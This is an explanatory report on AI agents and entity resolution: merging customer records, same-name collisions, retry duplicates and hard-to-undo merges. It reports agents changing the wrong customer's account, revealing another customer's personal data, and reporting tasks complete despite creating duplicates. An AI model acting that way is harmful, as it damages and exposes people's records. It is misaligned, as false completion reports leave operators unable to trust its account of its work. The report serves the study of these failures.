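An agent can still be more careful with common names than with rare ones, because the name is part of the request. But it will then question a match to the only Maria Garcia in a small file as often as a match to one of two. To be more careful only when there are two, it needs a search that reveals the second person or a user who can settle the matter.

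### Two customers with the same name and zip code

In tau-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the agent chats with a simulated shopper, looks up the shopper's account by name and zip code, and then changes or cancels orders. If several customers match, the lookup returns only the first, with no sign that others matched. This causes no trouble in the published test because no two of its 500 customers share a name and zip code.

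Zhao and colleagues added a second customer to 87 of the retail tasks. The new customer had the shopper's name, city and zip code, but a different street, email address and order history. A language model played the shopper. Thirteen earlier agents each handled every task once, which gives 1,131 conversations per condition.

When the lookup returned the added customer first, the agents changed that customer's records or used their payment method in 23.2% of conversations. In 18.7% of conversations, they did so without questioning whether they had the right account. They also revealed the added customer's data in 92.7% of conversations, such as an order number, an email address or a full street address. They completed only 10.2% of the tasks, compared with 64.7% when there was just one customer. When the lookup returned the right customer first, the agents made no wrong changes and leaked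 no such data.

The wrong account contained none of the orders the shopper asked about. This should have made the agents suspicious, and it probably prevented some wrong changes. An agent would get no such warning if the request could apply to any account, such as a change of address.

The newest models made the same mistake. In 40 conversations each, Claude Opus 5.5 changed the wrong account 11 times and GPT-6.1 sol did so 7 times. Both models open a second record whenever the search count shows one, but this lookup didn't give them a second record to open.

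Warnings helped little. The 13 agents made 211 unquestioned changes to the wrong account with the original lookup, 189 when their instructions told them to ask about ambiguous matches, and 178 when the lookup's result noted that other customers might match. Adding a rule that a result with that note does not identify the customer stopped the two newest models from changing wrong accounts, but only because they stopped changing accounts altogether. With the note and the rule, and a shopper who could give a street address, they completed 2 of 80 tasks even when there was only one customer. Without the note and the rule, they had completed 67.

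### Three other lookups

Zhao and colleagues then changed the lookup. Many of the original shoppers knew only their name and zip code, so no question could have told them apart from the other customer. For the comparison below, the simulated shopper also knew its street address and would give it if asked. The first three rows average over both orders, so the original lookup returned the right customer in half of these conversations.

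| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Leaked the other customer's data | Named the other customer's street | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with the street partly masked | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Having the lookup list every match prevented most of the wrong changes, but agents often opened both accounts to compare them and then told the shopper what they had found. This is a privacy problem, and it also makes the shopper's answer much less useful, because a question helps only if the answer can distinguish the two people. In the runs with the original shopper, agents changed the wrong account 86 times with this lookup, and 67 of those changes came after the agent had raised a doubt about the account. According to a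 language model that classified the shopper's replies, 36 of the 67 followed a reply that only confirmed the agent's choice. The simulated shopper didn't know its own email address and often picked one that the agent had just read out.

The masked lookup hid part of the house number, so the agent saw "7** Park Avenue" for one customer and "2** Elm Street" for the other. Wrong changes almost disappeared, but agents asked the shopper to choose between the two addresses, naming the other customer's street in nearly two-thirds of the conversations where this could happen.

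When several customers matched, the street check returned none of them, and the agent had to ask for the street address. The check released an account only if the address matched one of those customers. If the shopper is truthful and knows the address, this design makes wrong changes and leaks impossible, so the zeros in the table are expected. The new finding is that agents completed about as many tasks with the check (66.5%) as they did with a single customer (66.0%).

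The check specified which detail the agent should ask for and withheld both accounts until the shopper supplied it. A lookup that lists every match might do nearly as well if the agent were instructed to ask for the street first, but Zhao and colleagues did not test that. They also did not test the check with shoppers who lie or have forgotten the address on file. Anyone who knows a customer's street can pass the check, so a firm would still need proper authentication. A father and son who share a name and an address would get an error message, but neither record would be changed.

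### How likely is such a collision?

These percentages apply only when two customers match on every detail the lookup uses. Zhao and colleagues created these matches in one retail setting, and the 87 tasks come from just 38 customers. The percentages therefore don't show how often deployed agents change the wrong person's record, and the study documents no real case of an agent doing so.

Lookups that return only the first match also seem to be rare. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to read the code of 418 lookup tools and found only four clear cases, three of them in benchmarks. More often, a search stops after a fixed number of results without indicating that there are more. Among the search tools for real services that had such a limit, 40% had this fault. In most of these cases, the underlying service had reported that there were more results, but the tool built for agents dropped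 that information. The researchers chose the tools by hand, so the share may differ elsewhere.

Nearly all of these tools return at least ten results, so two customers named Sophia Silva would both appear. But if a name were as common as Maria Garcia is at Harris Health, the agent would see ten records, find one that seems to fit, and have no indication that it had missed the rest.

### Creating a second record for the same person

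An agent can also cause a false split when its search fails to find a customer's existing record and it creates a second one. The experiments below show how this can happen, but they don't measure how often agents do it with people's records.

People are hard to find when their contact details differ from the ones on file. *Autonomous ETL Pipelines for Salesforce M&A Consolidation* (2026) simulates two companies combining their customer databases with a rule-based matcher. The matcher was right about 99.7% of the contacts it marked as duplicates, but it found only about 80% of the actual duplicates. In one run it missed 409 pairs, none of which shared an email address, because one of the records had a personal address or no address. In a third of those pairs, at least one record also lacked a phone number. An agent that looks customers up by email address would miss the same people and create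 new records for them.

A search by name can also miss the right record, and adding detail to the query can make this more likely. Some search tools return a record only if it contains every word of the query. An agent that uses such a tool to search for "Maria Elena Garcia" won't find her record if it lists her only as "Maria Garcia".

An agent may also create a new record when it should have changed an existing one. The agent that Allard and colleagues tested recorded another lesson about a calendar event it had to reschedule. It had created a new event and left the original in place. If an agent handled a customer's new phone number the same way, the customer would have two records, only one of them current.

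Technical faults also cause duplicates. An agent asks a service to create something, receives no reply, and has to decide whether to try again. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) studied this with nine models and six simulated services, in which agents charged cards, published posts and opened support tickets. Their instructions were to perform each action exactly once.

When the request had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. When the original request was delayed, they created one in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then the original arrived. In all 123 runs where an agent waited at least a minute before trying again, it still created a duplicate. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the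 task.

Li proves a result similar to the one about the two Maria Garcias. A delayed request looks exactly like a failed one until it arrives, so the agent cannot tell them apart by checking unless it knows the longest possible delay. Here too, the remedy depends on the service, which must accept a unique reference called an idempotency key. The agent attaches the key to its request and sends the same key when it tries again, so the service can recognise the repeat and ignore it. When every service accepted such keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

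*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes an experiment in a setting close to a customer database, where an agent had to activate a customer on an unreliable service. An agent that simply retried after each error repeated the activation in 20%, 44% or 72% of runs, depending on how severe the faults were. Checking before retrying reduced these rates to 0%, 16% and 20%.

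Recent models still make this mistake. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested agents by deliberately introducing faults. Claude Fable 5.1 mishandled a failed request in 11.8% of these runs and Claude Opus 5 in 27.3%. In about a third of those cases, or roughly 4% of Fable 5.1's runs and 10% of Opus 5's, the repeated request took effect a second time.

Idempotency keys prevent duplicates only when the same request is repeated. If a customer ordered last year from a work address and writes today from a personal one, the two requests to create a record are separate, and only a better search would catch the duplicate.

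## How can one wrong link join many people?

The usual way to form clusters is to put records A, B and C together whenever A matches B and B matches C. This rule is called *transitive closure*, or chaining.

The rule would be safe if every match were correct, since A, B and C would then be the same person. But a matcher only estimates whether two records match, and its estimates can contradict each other. The survey *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) notes that most methods that score pairs treat each pair as independent of the others and ignore the consequences of transitivity.

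Programs use chaining because it finds matches that a direct comparison would miss. Suppose Maria Garcia of Elm Street marries, becomes Maria Lopez, and moves to Oak Avenue a few months later. Her oldest and newest records share only a first name. A record from the months in between, for Maria Lopez of Elm Street, resembles both and connects them.

Chaining also saves work. Fu and colleagues explain that once a system has matched A with B and B with C, it doesn't need to ask a language model whether A matches C. But the skipped comparison is the one most likely to expose a mistake.

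### A sparse record between two full ones

Pavani and colleagues illustrate the danger with three restaurant records. The goal is one cluster per location.

| Record | Name | Phone | Address | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sakura Sushi | 503-0147 | 42 Oak St | Portland |
| 2 | Sakura Sushi | – | – | – |
| 3 | Sakura Sushi | 206-9283 | 8 Elm Ave | Seattle |

The matcher gives the nearly empty record a score of 0.91 against the Portland record and 0.88 against the Seattle one. Both scores are high enough to count as matches because the nearly empty record has nothing that conflicts with either restaurant. Chaining then puts the Portland and Seattle records in one cluster, although the matcher never compared the two records and their phone numbers, addresses and cities all differ.

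The two scores can't both be right as probabilities. The record describes at most one location, so its chances of being Portland and of being Seattle can't total more than 1, but here they total 1.79. A program that scores each pair separately won't detect this conflict.

The same thing can happen with people. Suppose a firm has full records for Julia Garcia in Portland and Jorge Garcia in Seattle, and a third record that holds only the name "J. Garcia". A good matcher would not link Julia's record directly to Jorge's, but "J. Garcia" fits them both. If the matcher accepts both links, chaining merges Julia's and Jorge's records.

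A matcher should not accept either link on such thin evidence. With the illustrative figures used for the two Maria Garcias, agreement on the surname multiplies the odds of a match by 95. If one forename in ten starts with J, agreement on the initial multiplies them by about another 9.5. Starting from prior odds of 1 to 10,000, the probability that "J. Garcia" is Julia is only about 8%, but a score that leaves out the prior would be 0.999. Trained matchers can make a similar mistake if, as Pavani and colleagues warn, their training data contain fewer sparse records than the data they are later used on.

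### When chaining helps and when it fails

Pavani and colleagues tested chaining on six public datasets. Their baseline was center clustering, which adds a record to a cluster only if it links directly to the cluster's central record. They also tested their own method, verified merging, which checks clusters against each other before joining them. Each figure comes from a single run.

| Dataset | F1, center clustering | F1, chaining | F1, verified merging | Precision, center clustering | Precision, chaining |
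|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cora (research papers) | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 | 0.986 | 0.914 |
| Geographic Settlements (places) | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 | 0.994 | 0.720 |
| DBLP-Scholar (research papers) | 0.424 | 0.371 | 0.477 | 0.411 | 0.312 |
| MusicBrainz (songs) | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 | 0.509 | 0.000 |
| North Carolina voters | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.001 |

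On Cora, where a paper has about ten records on average, center clustering scattered each paper's records over many clusters. Chaining raised recall from about 19% to 86% (calculated from the published F1 and precision) and lowered precision only a little.

When chaining was used on the five million voter records, only about one in a thousand pairs of records in the same cluster belonged to the same person. Leipzig University's *Benchmark datasets for entity resolution* describes the records as real entries from the state's voter registry with artificial duplicates added. Each record has only a name, surname, suburb and postcode. Without a birth date, two John Smiths in the same suburb look like one man.

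Precision can fall this far because a wrong link joins whole clusters. If one cluster has m records and the other has n, a single wrong link between them creates m × n wrong pairs. Suppose 500 people have two records each, and a matcher finds all 500 correct links but also makes 499 wrong ones that string the people together. Half of its links are right, but chaining puts all 1,000 records in one cluster, where only 500 of the 499,500 pairs (0.1%) are right. These percentages match the precision figures for the voters, though the real clusters were no doubt less tidy.

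A matcher with the same error rate also becomes more dangerous as the file grows. Suppose any two people have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrongly linked. In a file of 10,000 people, each person has about 0.1 wrong links on average, and most wrong clusters contain only two or three people. In a file of a million, the average is 10, and nearly everyone ends up in one giant cluster. A standard result about random networks is that a giant cluster starts to form when the average passes one wrong link per person. Real wrong links are concentrated around common names and sparse records rather than spread at random, so large clusters can form there long before the average reaches one.

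Pavani and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that their own results fit poorly: chaining is safe if precision is above 0.9 beforehand, and creates giant clusters if it is below 0.5. Precision on Geographic Settlements fell from 0.994 to 0.720, while precision on DBLP-Scholar started at 0.411 and fell relatively little. One likely reason is that center clustering ignores many of the links between clusters, so wrong links there don't lower precision until chaining uses them.

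Testing the matcher on labelled pairs does not reliably show how accurate the clusters will be, either. On the voter data, the best matcher had an F1 of 0.993 on held-out pairs, yet half of the pairs that center clustering put together were wrong. The test pairs probably included far fewer chance resemblances than the full file.

### Stricter thresholds for sparse records

The first remedy is to require a higher score for linking two records when few fields are filled in on both. Pavani and colleagues group pairs of records by the number of such fields and learn a threshold for each group. A group with fewer of these fields can never have a lower threshold than a group with more.

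They measured the effect by purity, the share of records that belong to the main entity in their cluster. Purity rose from 77.7% to 86.1% on MusicBrainz, from 97.4% to 98.9% on the voters and from 51.6% to 53.1% on Restaurants, where few fields are empty. Purity doesn't count false splits, so a program that never joined any records would score 100%. The gains therefore don't show how many false splits were added.

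The range of thresholds that work can be narrow. The nearly empty Sakura record belongs to the Portland restaurant. A threshold of 0.90 would keep its link to Portland and reject the one to Seattle, but a threshold of 0.95 would reject both and leave the Portland restaurant with two separate records. Stricter thresholds also wouldn't separate a father and son whose full records agree on name and address.

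### Vetoes on conflicting identifiers

Pavani and colleagues then added the hard vetoes described earlier to the stricter thresholds. Purity rose from 53.1% to 84.4% on Restaurants and from 86.1% to 89.7% on MusicBrainz. It changed by 0.3 points or less on the other four datasets.

A veto on pairs can't stop a bridge record from joining two people, though. "J. Garcia" has no phone number, so neither of its links triggers the veto. Julia and Jorge have different numbers, but the program never compares their records. The veto works here only if it applies to the whole cluster, so that no cluster can contain two conflicting identifiers.

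Vetoes also need an identifier that stays the same. Pavani and colleagues quote a rule that a different phone number means a different restaurant. The same rule applied to people would split the records of everyone who has changed their number.

### Checking clusters before joining them

Verified merging compares records that chaining would join without comparing. Each record first joins only its highest-scoring neighbour, so "J. Garcia" might join Julia. The program then treats the link between "J. Garcia" and Jorge as a proposal to join the two clusters. Before accepting it, the program picks up to three typical records from each cluster and compares each one with all those picked from the other, applying the vetoes. If any pair fails, the clusters stay apart. Julia's record conflicts with Jorge's, so the program rejects the proposal.

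This method had the best F1 on four of the six datasets, counting two ties. On Geographic Settlements, it raised F1 from 0.889 to 0.972, whereas chaining had lowered it. But it depends on the same matcher that made the wrong links. On the voter data, it prevented the collapse but repaired nothing, and half of the pairs were still wrong. Leipzig University describes the duplicates in MusicBrainz as heavily corrupted to make the test hard. On that dataset, the method halved the F1 of center clustering.

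Verified merging also causes false splits, because one disagreement is enough to keep two clusters apart. On Cora, it had higher precision than chaining (99.4% against 91.4%) but lower recall (about 78% against 86%). It would tend to split the records of people whose details have changed. If Maria's Elm Street records and her Oak Avenue record have different surnames, addresses and phone numbers, comparing them directly could undo the match made through the in-between record.

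### The trade between false merges and false splits

The largest comparison of methods on real people's records comes from South Africa. In *Probabilistic linkage with graphs*, Lauren, White and colleagues (2026) grouped 6.9 million HIV-related laboratory records and checked the results against national ID numbers where those existed. The table shows four of the methods they tried.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
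|---|---|---|
| Center clustering | 97.0% | 77.6% |
| Chaining | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| Leiden, with adjustments | 95.9% | 95.1% |
| Fast greedy | 60.9% | 99.4% |

Center clustering was slightly more precise than chaining but missed about three times as many true matches. A missed match can leave an earlier test result out of a patient's history. Fast greedy, which keeps joining neighbouring groups while a measure of overall density rises, found nearly every true match by merging the records of very large numbers of different patients.

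Chaining looks much better here than on the voter data, partly because Lauren and colleagues chose the threshold that gave it the best F1 on records with known answers. They also compared each record with one reference record from its cluster, so a misplaced record counted once however large the cluster was. Counting every pair, as Pavani and colleagues did, makes a giant cluster look far worse.

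Leiden, an algorithm for finding communities in networks, had better precision and recall than chaining because it uses the pattern of links around each record. It keeps a link of middling strength if the records around it are closely connected, and tends to cut a lone link between two dense groups. Most of the improvement came from recovering missed matches, and precision rose by less than a point.

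One of the adjustments rejoins any two clusters connected by a link that scores 0.99 or more, so a single wrong link with a score that high can still merge two people. The pattern of links also helps little when people have few records. If a wrong link connects two Maria Garcias who have one record each, there are no other links to suggest that they are different women.

### An agent that merges as it goes

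An agent that merges pairs one after another is also chaining, because it compares each new record with the result of earlier merges. The closest experiments used companies, so the account of how this goes wrong for people's records is largely an inference from how merging works.

Suppose the agent merges the two Maria Garcias from the firm's database. The new record has one woman's email address and the other's phone number. The agent then merges in a record with the same email address, and another with the same phone number. Both later matches look excellent because each agrees exactly with a detail in the merged record. After a single bad judgment, the agent has combined four records of two women.

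Research on conventional programs describes the same mechanism. *Another Generic Setting for Entity Resolution* (2023) notes that merging can create new matches, some of which appear only after several merges. In the system described in *ERBlox* (2016), if one record matches a second and the second matches a third, merging them in turn gives all three the same values, even if the first and third don't match. *ERBlox* mentions "negative rules", which forbid certain merges, as a possible way to prevent this.

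Merging records one pair at a time can sometimes keep two people's records separate. If the agent merges "J. Garcia" with Julia first, the merged record has Julia's phone number and city, which conflict with Jorge's and give the agent a reason not to merge his record too. But if "J. Garcia" was Jorge, his details are now in Julia's record, and the outcome depended on which record the agent opened first. This protection also disappears if the database keeps every phone number and address from the records it merges, because a record with several of each can match many people.

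Han and colleagues tested whether one false merge makes another more likely. They showed language models four records, described as verified records of one company, and asked whether a new record belonged with them. In one version, all four were correct. In the other, the researchers replaced one with a record of a similarly named company, and the new record belonged to that second company.

The swap raised the rate of wrong acceptances in all six open models, for example from 30.8% to 55.1% in Qwen2.5-32B. The rate rose from 7.5% to 14.2% in Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 13.2% to 24.5% in Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning. It also rose in Sonnet 5 without reasoning, but that increase could be due to chance. The models still saw four separate records, so they could have noticed that one didn't match the others. An agent reading a merged record sees only one set of values, with no sign that they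 came from two people.

Han and colleagues had the open models add records one at a time to growing clusters. When a cluster reached certain sizes, they compared each member again with its first record and removed any that failed. This took more model calls and left F1 unchanged. Choosing a stricter threshold for admitting records worked better. With five of the six models, it found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true matches as comparing new records with only the first one, with no detectable loss of precision. But choosing the threshold required labelled examples from the same data, which an agent told to "clean up the duplicates" rarely has.

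An agent could still borrow the idea behind verified merging. If it links records instead of merging them, the originals remain available, and it can compare each new record with every original in the cluster before adding it. It would then notice that Julia and Jorge conflict. But it would also notice a conflict between Maria Garcia of Elm Street and Maria Lopez of Oak Avenue, who are the same woman, and if it treats every conflict as decisive, it will keep her records apart.

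## Why do these errors go unnoticed?

Unlike a bounced email or a failed payment, a false merge produces no error message, because every step works as designed. The database combines the two records the agent named, and the firm appears to have one fewer duplicate.

### The merge call succeeds either way

An agent usually merges records by calling a function with two record numbers. The function typically checks that both records exist and that the agent has permission to change them, then combines them and returns a success message. This message is the same whether the records describe one person or two, so an agent's report that it merged 214 duplicates may be based only on 214 successful calls.

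Suresh Babu and Indukuri use the term *entity binding failure* for cases where an agent takes the action the user meant, but on the wrong person or thing. In their tests, which covered 60 tasks and five models, agents that acted without first checking the target got it wrong in 24% to 26% of runs. No agent chose the wrong tool, so someone who monitored only whether the agents had called the right function would have seen no errors. The researchers designed the tasks around targets that are easy to confuse, so the error rate doesn't carry over to everyday work.

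Sometimes the user doesn't know that any matching took place. Neo4j's *Entity resolution and deduplication* describes a memory system for agents that stores the people and things mentioned in messages. Since version 0.7.0, the software has tried by default to match each new mention to an existing entry. Earlier versions stored a separate entry for each way of writing a name. The documentation warns that it's impossible to tell from names alone whether "Maya Chen" and "M. Chen" are the same person, but a user who only wanted the agent to remember a conversation may never read it.

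### The merged record looks better than its parts

The two Maria Garcia records in the firm's database each have four of six fields filled in, and the merged record has all six, so a data-quality report that counts empty fields would show an improvement.

The merged record also looks normal, because the original records held too little information to contradict each other. Staff who open it see a customer with an email address, a phone number, some orders and a debt, like many other customers.

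GraphAware makes software for analysing networks of people and events. By default, the software shows merged records to an analyst as "a single, unified person", which the company describes as an advantage. The software keeps the source records, but an analyst who sees one person has little reason to open them.

If the original records conflicted, the merge may have removed the conflict. Suppose one record gave a birth year of 1961 and the other 1990, and the survivorship rule kept the more recent entry. The merged record now has a single, plausible birth year, and the best evidence of the mistake is gone unless the database kept the other value.

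### The duplicate count improves

Firms usually judge a clean-up by how many duplicates it removed. Merging two records lowers the total by one whether or not they belong to the same person, so a wrong merge is counted as a removed duplicate.

Suppose a file holds 10,000 records of 9,000 people, 1,000 of whom have two records each. An agent correctly merges 900 of the duplicates, misses the other 100, and also merges 100 pairs of strangers. The file now has 9,000 records, which matches the number of people, even though it contains 100 false merges and 100 false splits. An agent that merged another 200 pairs of strangers would report 200 more duplicates removed.

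*VMSA* (2026), a paper on systems that analyse long videos, reports that its software merged 587,736 descriptions of entities from separate video segments into 36,482 records, a reduction of 93.8%. This figure doesn't show whether the merges were correct, since software that put everything into one record would have reached almost 100%. But the paper also counts merging errors, using a language model as an auditor.

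Running the duplicate search again won't find false merges, because the search looks for pairs of records and each wrongly merged pair is now a single record. It can still find duplicates that the agent failed to merge, since both records remain in the file.

### The person described hears nothing

Either of the two Maria Garcias could spot the mistake at once if she saw the merged record, but the firm has no reason to contact them about a merge it believes is right. The merge can also redirect the ordinary messages that might have alerted them. If the firm keeps only the first woman's address, the second stops receiving invoices and order confirmations, and she may not learn of the error until it causes her a problem.

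### False splits are easier to see

A false split leaves one customer with two records. Anyone who searches for her name can find both, and she may notice that the firm writes to her twice. The missing history is harder to notice, because a support worker who opens only one record sees a short but coherent history, with no sign that the rest is stored elsewhere.

Senzing, which sells entity resolution software, describes an organisation whose models flagged a long-time customer's legitimate activity as suspicious. The organisation spent time tuning the models, with little effect. The problem was in her records, which were scattered over several systems under different names and identifiers, so the models treated her as several people. This is a vendor's anecdote, but it shows how a false split can look like a fault in whatever program uses the data.

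### Wrong details in a correct answer

An agent can also mix up two people without changing the database. Suppose it looks up both Maria Garcias, picks the right one and tells a colleague that she has an unpaid invoice, which actually belongs to the other. *Phantom Merge* (Zhu, Guo and Dong, 2026) studied this kind of misattribution in agents' answers. The entities were mainly products and other things, not people, but the paper measured how often these errors occur in runs that count as successes.

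Their definition starts from the *anchor*, the entity that the agent settles on in its final answer. A phantom merge is a claim about the anchor that is unsupported by anything the agent saw about it, and that also fits at least one of three descriptions:

- *Cross-entity misattribution*: the agent saw the value, but it belonged to a different entity. The other woman's invoice is an example.
- *Constraint-to-anchor projection*: the agent states something the user asked for as if it were a fact. For example, a shopper asks for a waterproof jacket, and the agent calls its choice waterproof although the listing doesn't mention it.
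- *Anchor-slot fabrication*: the value contradicts what the agent saw about the anchor, and neither of the other descriptions applies.

Zhu and colleagues leave out invented claims that contradict nothing, which count as ordinary hallucination. Cross-entity misattribution is particularly easy to miss because the detail is real. Someone who checks whether a misattributed invoice appears anywhere in the agent's search results will find it.

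Zhu and colleagues tested four open-weight models on shopping tasks and three kinds of customer service. The table shows the share of runs with at least one phantom merge. The figure in brackets is the share among runs scored as correct.

| Domain | Mixtral-8x7B | Gemma-4-31B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 16.5% (18.4%) | 0.4% (0.5%) | 2.5% (0.0%) | 3.1% (1.3%) |
| Airline | 34.0% (32.0%) | 4.5% (4.1%) | 5.1% (2.4%) | 18.6% (5.1%) |
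| Telecom | 11.7% (7.7%) | 0.6% (0.9%) | 27.4% (5.6%) | 54.1% (17.1%) |
| Shopping | 33.0% (37.1%) | 41.7% (45.5%) | 26.8% (29.6%) | 46.8% (55.6%) |

A correct score was often weak evidence that a run was free of these errors. Mixtral made them about as often in its correct airline runs as in its airline runs overall, and in shopping all four models made them more often in correct runs than overall. The shopping rates don't show how common these errors are, though, because the researchers deliberately chose runs likely to contain them.

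Among customer-service runs that completed the task correctly, 32.0% of Mixtral's airline runs and 17.1% of Qwen's telecom runs contained an error, but the two models made different kinds of errors. Nearly all of Mixtral's airline errors (99.7%) were fabrications, so the model was rarely mixing up two entities. All of Qwen's telecom errors were details that belonged to another entity, which is much closer to the case of the two Maria Garcias. But Qwen completed only 41 of its 1,000 telecom tasks correctly, and 7 of those runs contained an error, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 31%.

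None of the four is a leading commercial model, and stronger agents may make fewer of these errors. A language model labelled the customer-service runs, and people checked 50 from each group.

Zhu and colleagues also built a detector that reads a model's internal state just before it writes a value. On the shopping test, the detector scored a randomly chosen wrong claim as riskier than a randomly chosen right one 96.2% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the best existing method they tried. The detector needs access to the model's internals, which firms that use a commercial model generally don't have.

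Their correction method replaces a flagged claim with the value the agent saw for the anchor, or deletes the claim if it can't recover one. This cut the share of runs with an error from 51.4% to 6.2% in shopping and from 20.1% to 1.1% in airline, but only from 52.4% to 47.6% in telecom. Deleting the flagged claims instead cut the telecom share to 1.6%, but left only about half as many claims in the answers. These results may somewhat overstate the improvement because the researchers assessed the corrected answers with the same detection procedure, plus manual spot checks.

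Neither the detector nor the correction is designed for errors already in the database. After a false merge, the other woman's invoice is in the record the agent is reading, so a claim that the customer owes it would count as supported.

### Checking a sample of merged records

The most direct way to find false merges is to check a random sample of clusters to see whether each contains only one person's records. The sample has to be large if the errors are rare. Suppose 0.5% of a firm's 50,000 clusters are false merges. A sample of 200 clusters has about a 37% chance of containing none of them. Even if all 200 are correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, or 750 clusters.

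The firm is more likely to find a large, wrongly merged cluster if it samples records rather than clusters. Suppose chaining has produced one cluster of 500 records, alongside 999 correct clusters of two. A random sample of 100 clusters has only a 10% chance of including the large one. A random sample of 100 records will almost certainly include some of its records, because it holds about a fifth of the file. The firm can then weight the results to estimate the share of clusters that are wrong. Binette's (2024) doctoral dissertation at Duke University develops methods for estimating and monitoring the performance of entity resolution systems.

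An audit can also focus on the pairs most likely to be informative. *Better Retrieval, Limited Clustering Gains* (2026), a study of company records in several languages, sorted pairs of records into groups and audited 137 pairs. These included all 14 pairs that the system had put in the same cluster but the reference labels marked as different companies. One reviewer, working with AI assistance, reached a verdict on 136 of the 137 and agreed with the labels every time, including on all 14 of these.

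This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. For 107 of the pairs, the reviewer cited only pages from one international register of company identifiers, and the paper acknowledges that repeated evidence from a register isn't independent confirmation. Records of people can be even harder to check. A reviewer comparing the two Maria Garcias may have only the details that misled the agent, and can make the same mistake.

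### Looking for impossible combinations

A program can search every cluster for details that can't all belong to one person, such as two birth dates, two national identity numbers, or a purchase made after a recorded death. This search doesn't require the right answers in advance, but it works only if the conflicting details were all kept, so it can't find two birth dates in a record that has room for only one.

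Checking merged records for conflicting details, such as different birth dates, also misses false merges when a record is incomplete. Suppose an agent has made 1,000 merges of two records each, of which 20 are false, and 60% of the original records had a birth date. If the missing dates are randomly distributed, both records have a date in about 36% of the merges, so the check would catch about 7 of the 20 false ones. If typing errors make the dates differ in 5% of the correct merges where both records have one, the check would also flag about 18 correct merges. If the agent had compared birth dates before merging, the check would find even fewer errors.

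Repeating the check can help because both people's activity continues to accumulate in the merged record. The record may look plausible in January but show in-store purchases in Portland and Seattle on the same afternoon in June.

In *Evaluation and Monitoring of Entity Resolution in Production Environments*, Korajčević, Demirović and Dubravić (2026) combine rules of this sort with continuous monitoring and synthetic data. Whoever creates synthetic records knows which ones belong together, so these records can reveal missed matches as well as wrong ones. In their experiments, the system had a precision of 0.99 but a recall of only 0.41. A firm that checked only its completed merges would have found almost nothing wrong, although the system missed more than half of the true matches.

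### Using a language model as an auditor

Language models can check far more merged records than people can. In *VMSA*, Claude Sonnet 5 checked the 36,482 merged video records for mistakes. It identified 73 records (about 0.2%) that combined different entities and 204 cases (about 0.6%) where descriptions of one entity remained separate. The rates were similar on a second set of videos.

These figures count what the model flagged, which can differ a lot from the actual number of errors. If Sonnet 5 raised no false alarms but caught only one false merge in five, the true rate would be 1%. If it wrongly flagged 0.2% of correct records, there might be no false merges. To tell these cases apart, someone has to check samples of both the records it flagged and the ones it passed.

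Language models can miss many errors even when they have the relevant evidence. Zhu and colleagues tested several as checkers on their shopping data. One that had to cite evidence for each claim caught 79% of the wrong claims but rejected 21% of the right ones. Another that was given only the anchor's own evidence caught 59% of the wrong claims and rejected 15% of the right ones.

Whether an auditor catches a false merge probably also depends on how it sees the records. Han and colleagues found that models accept another person's record into a cluster more readily as the cluster grows, and more readily still when the cluster already contains one of that person's records. An auditor that checks whether each record belongs with the rest of its cluster is doing a similar task, so it may be especially likely to approve a false merge that has since attracted more of the second person's records.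 Comparing the original records two at a time might catch more of these errors, but it takes more model calls.

Cost may limit how much a firm checks. Hightouch's *LLM Judges for Identity Resolution at 4x Lower Cost* describes a system in which Jev, a fast and cheap model, judges matches and calls Claude Opus for help. The company, which sells identity resolution software, says the system came close to Opus's accuracy at less than a quarter of the cost. That makes it practical to audit more records, but the system would probably repeat many of Opus's mistakes.

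Auditing is much easier if the matching program logs its decisions. *L3*, the documentation for a small project that matches election candidates, describes a log of every comparison, including those not sent to a language model. The project found a false match for a "Robert Williams Jr" with a score of 0.862, above its threshold at the time of 0.82 for accepting matches automatically. With such a log, someone who finds one bad match can look up every other pair that the program accepted with a similar score.

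## Why is a wrong merge hard to undo?

Merging two records takes one command. To reverse the merge, a firm has to recover what each record held beforehand and then work out which person each later entry belongs to. Good record-keeping solves the first problem, but the later entries may be impossible to separate because new information about both people went into the same record.

### What happens to each field

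Suppose the two Maria Garcias in the firm's database are different women, each record also has a number, a preferred language and a marketing setting, and an agent merges the second record into the first. The table applies the default rules that two widely used customer databases use to decide which values to keep. The HubSpot column follows HubSpot's *Merge records*, and the Salesforce column follows Salesforce's *Merging Records*, which covers merges by a program.

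| Field | First record | Second record | After a HubSpot merge | After a Salesforce merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record number | 101 | 202 | A new number | 101 |
| Email | Her address | Empty | First woman's | First woman's |
| Phone | Empty | Her number | Second woman's | Empty |
| Preferred language | Spanish | English | Spanish | Spanish |
| Receives marketing | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attached records | Last spring's orders | Unpaid invoice | Both | Both |

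HubSpot generally keeps the first record's values and fills any gaps from the second. Salesforce keeps the main record's fields even where they are empty, so the second woman's phone number disappears unless the program copies it across before the merge.

HubSpot keeps the old values in the merged record's history. But when a merge changes a value, HubSpot shows the date of the merge, not the date someone first entered the value. The second woman's phone number may be years old and still look new, and another program that selects the most recent value would use it.

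For marketing settings, HubSpot keeps the "most marketable" status, so the first woman will start getting marketing emails that the firm had switched off for her. HubSpot also adds some counts together. If the merged record shows five submitted forms, you can't tell from the total whether the women submitted three and two or four and one.

### Orders, messages and old record numbers

The unpaid invoice originally pointed to record 202. Salesforce deletes that record and attaches the invoice to record 101. Unless the firm logged the change, the invoice now looks as if it had always belonged to the first woman.

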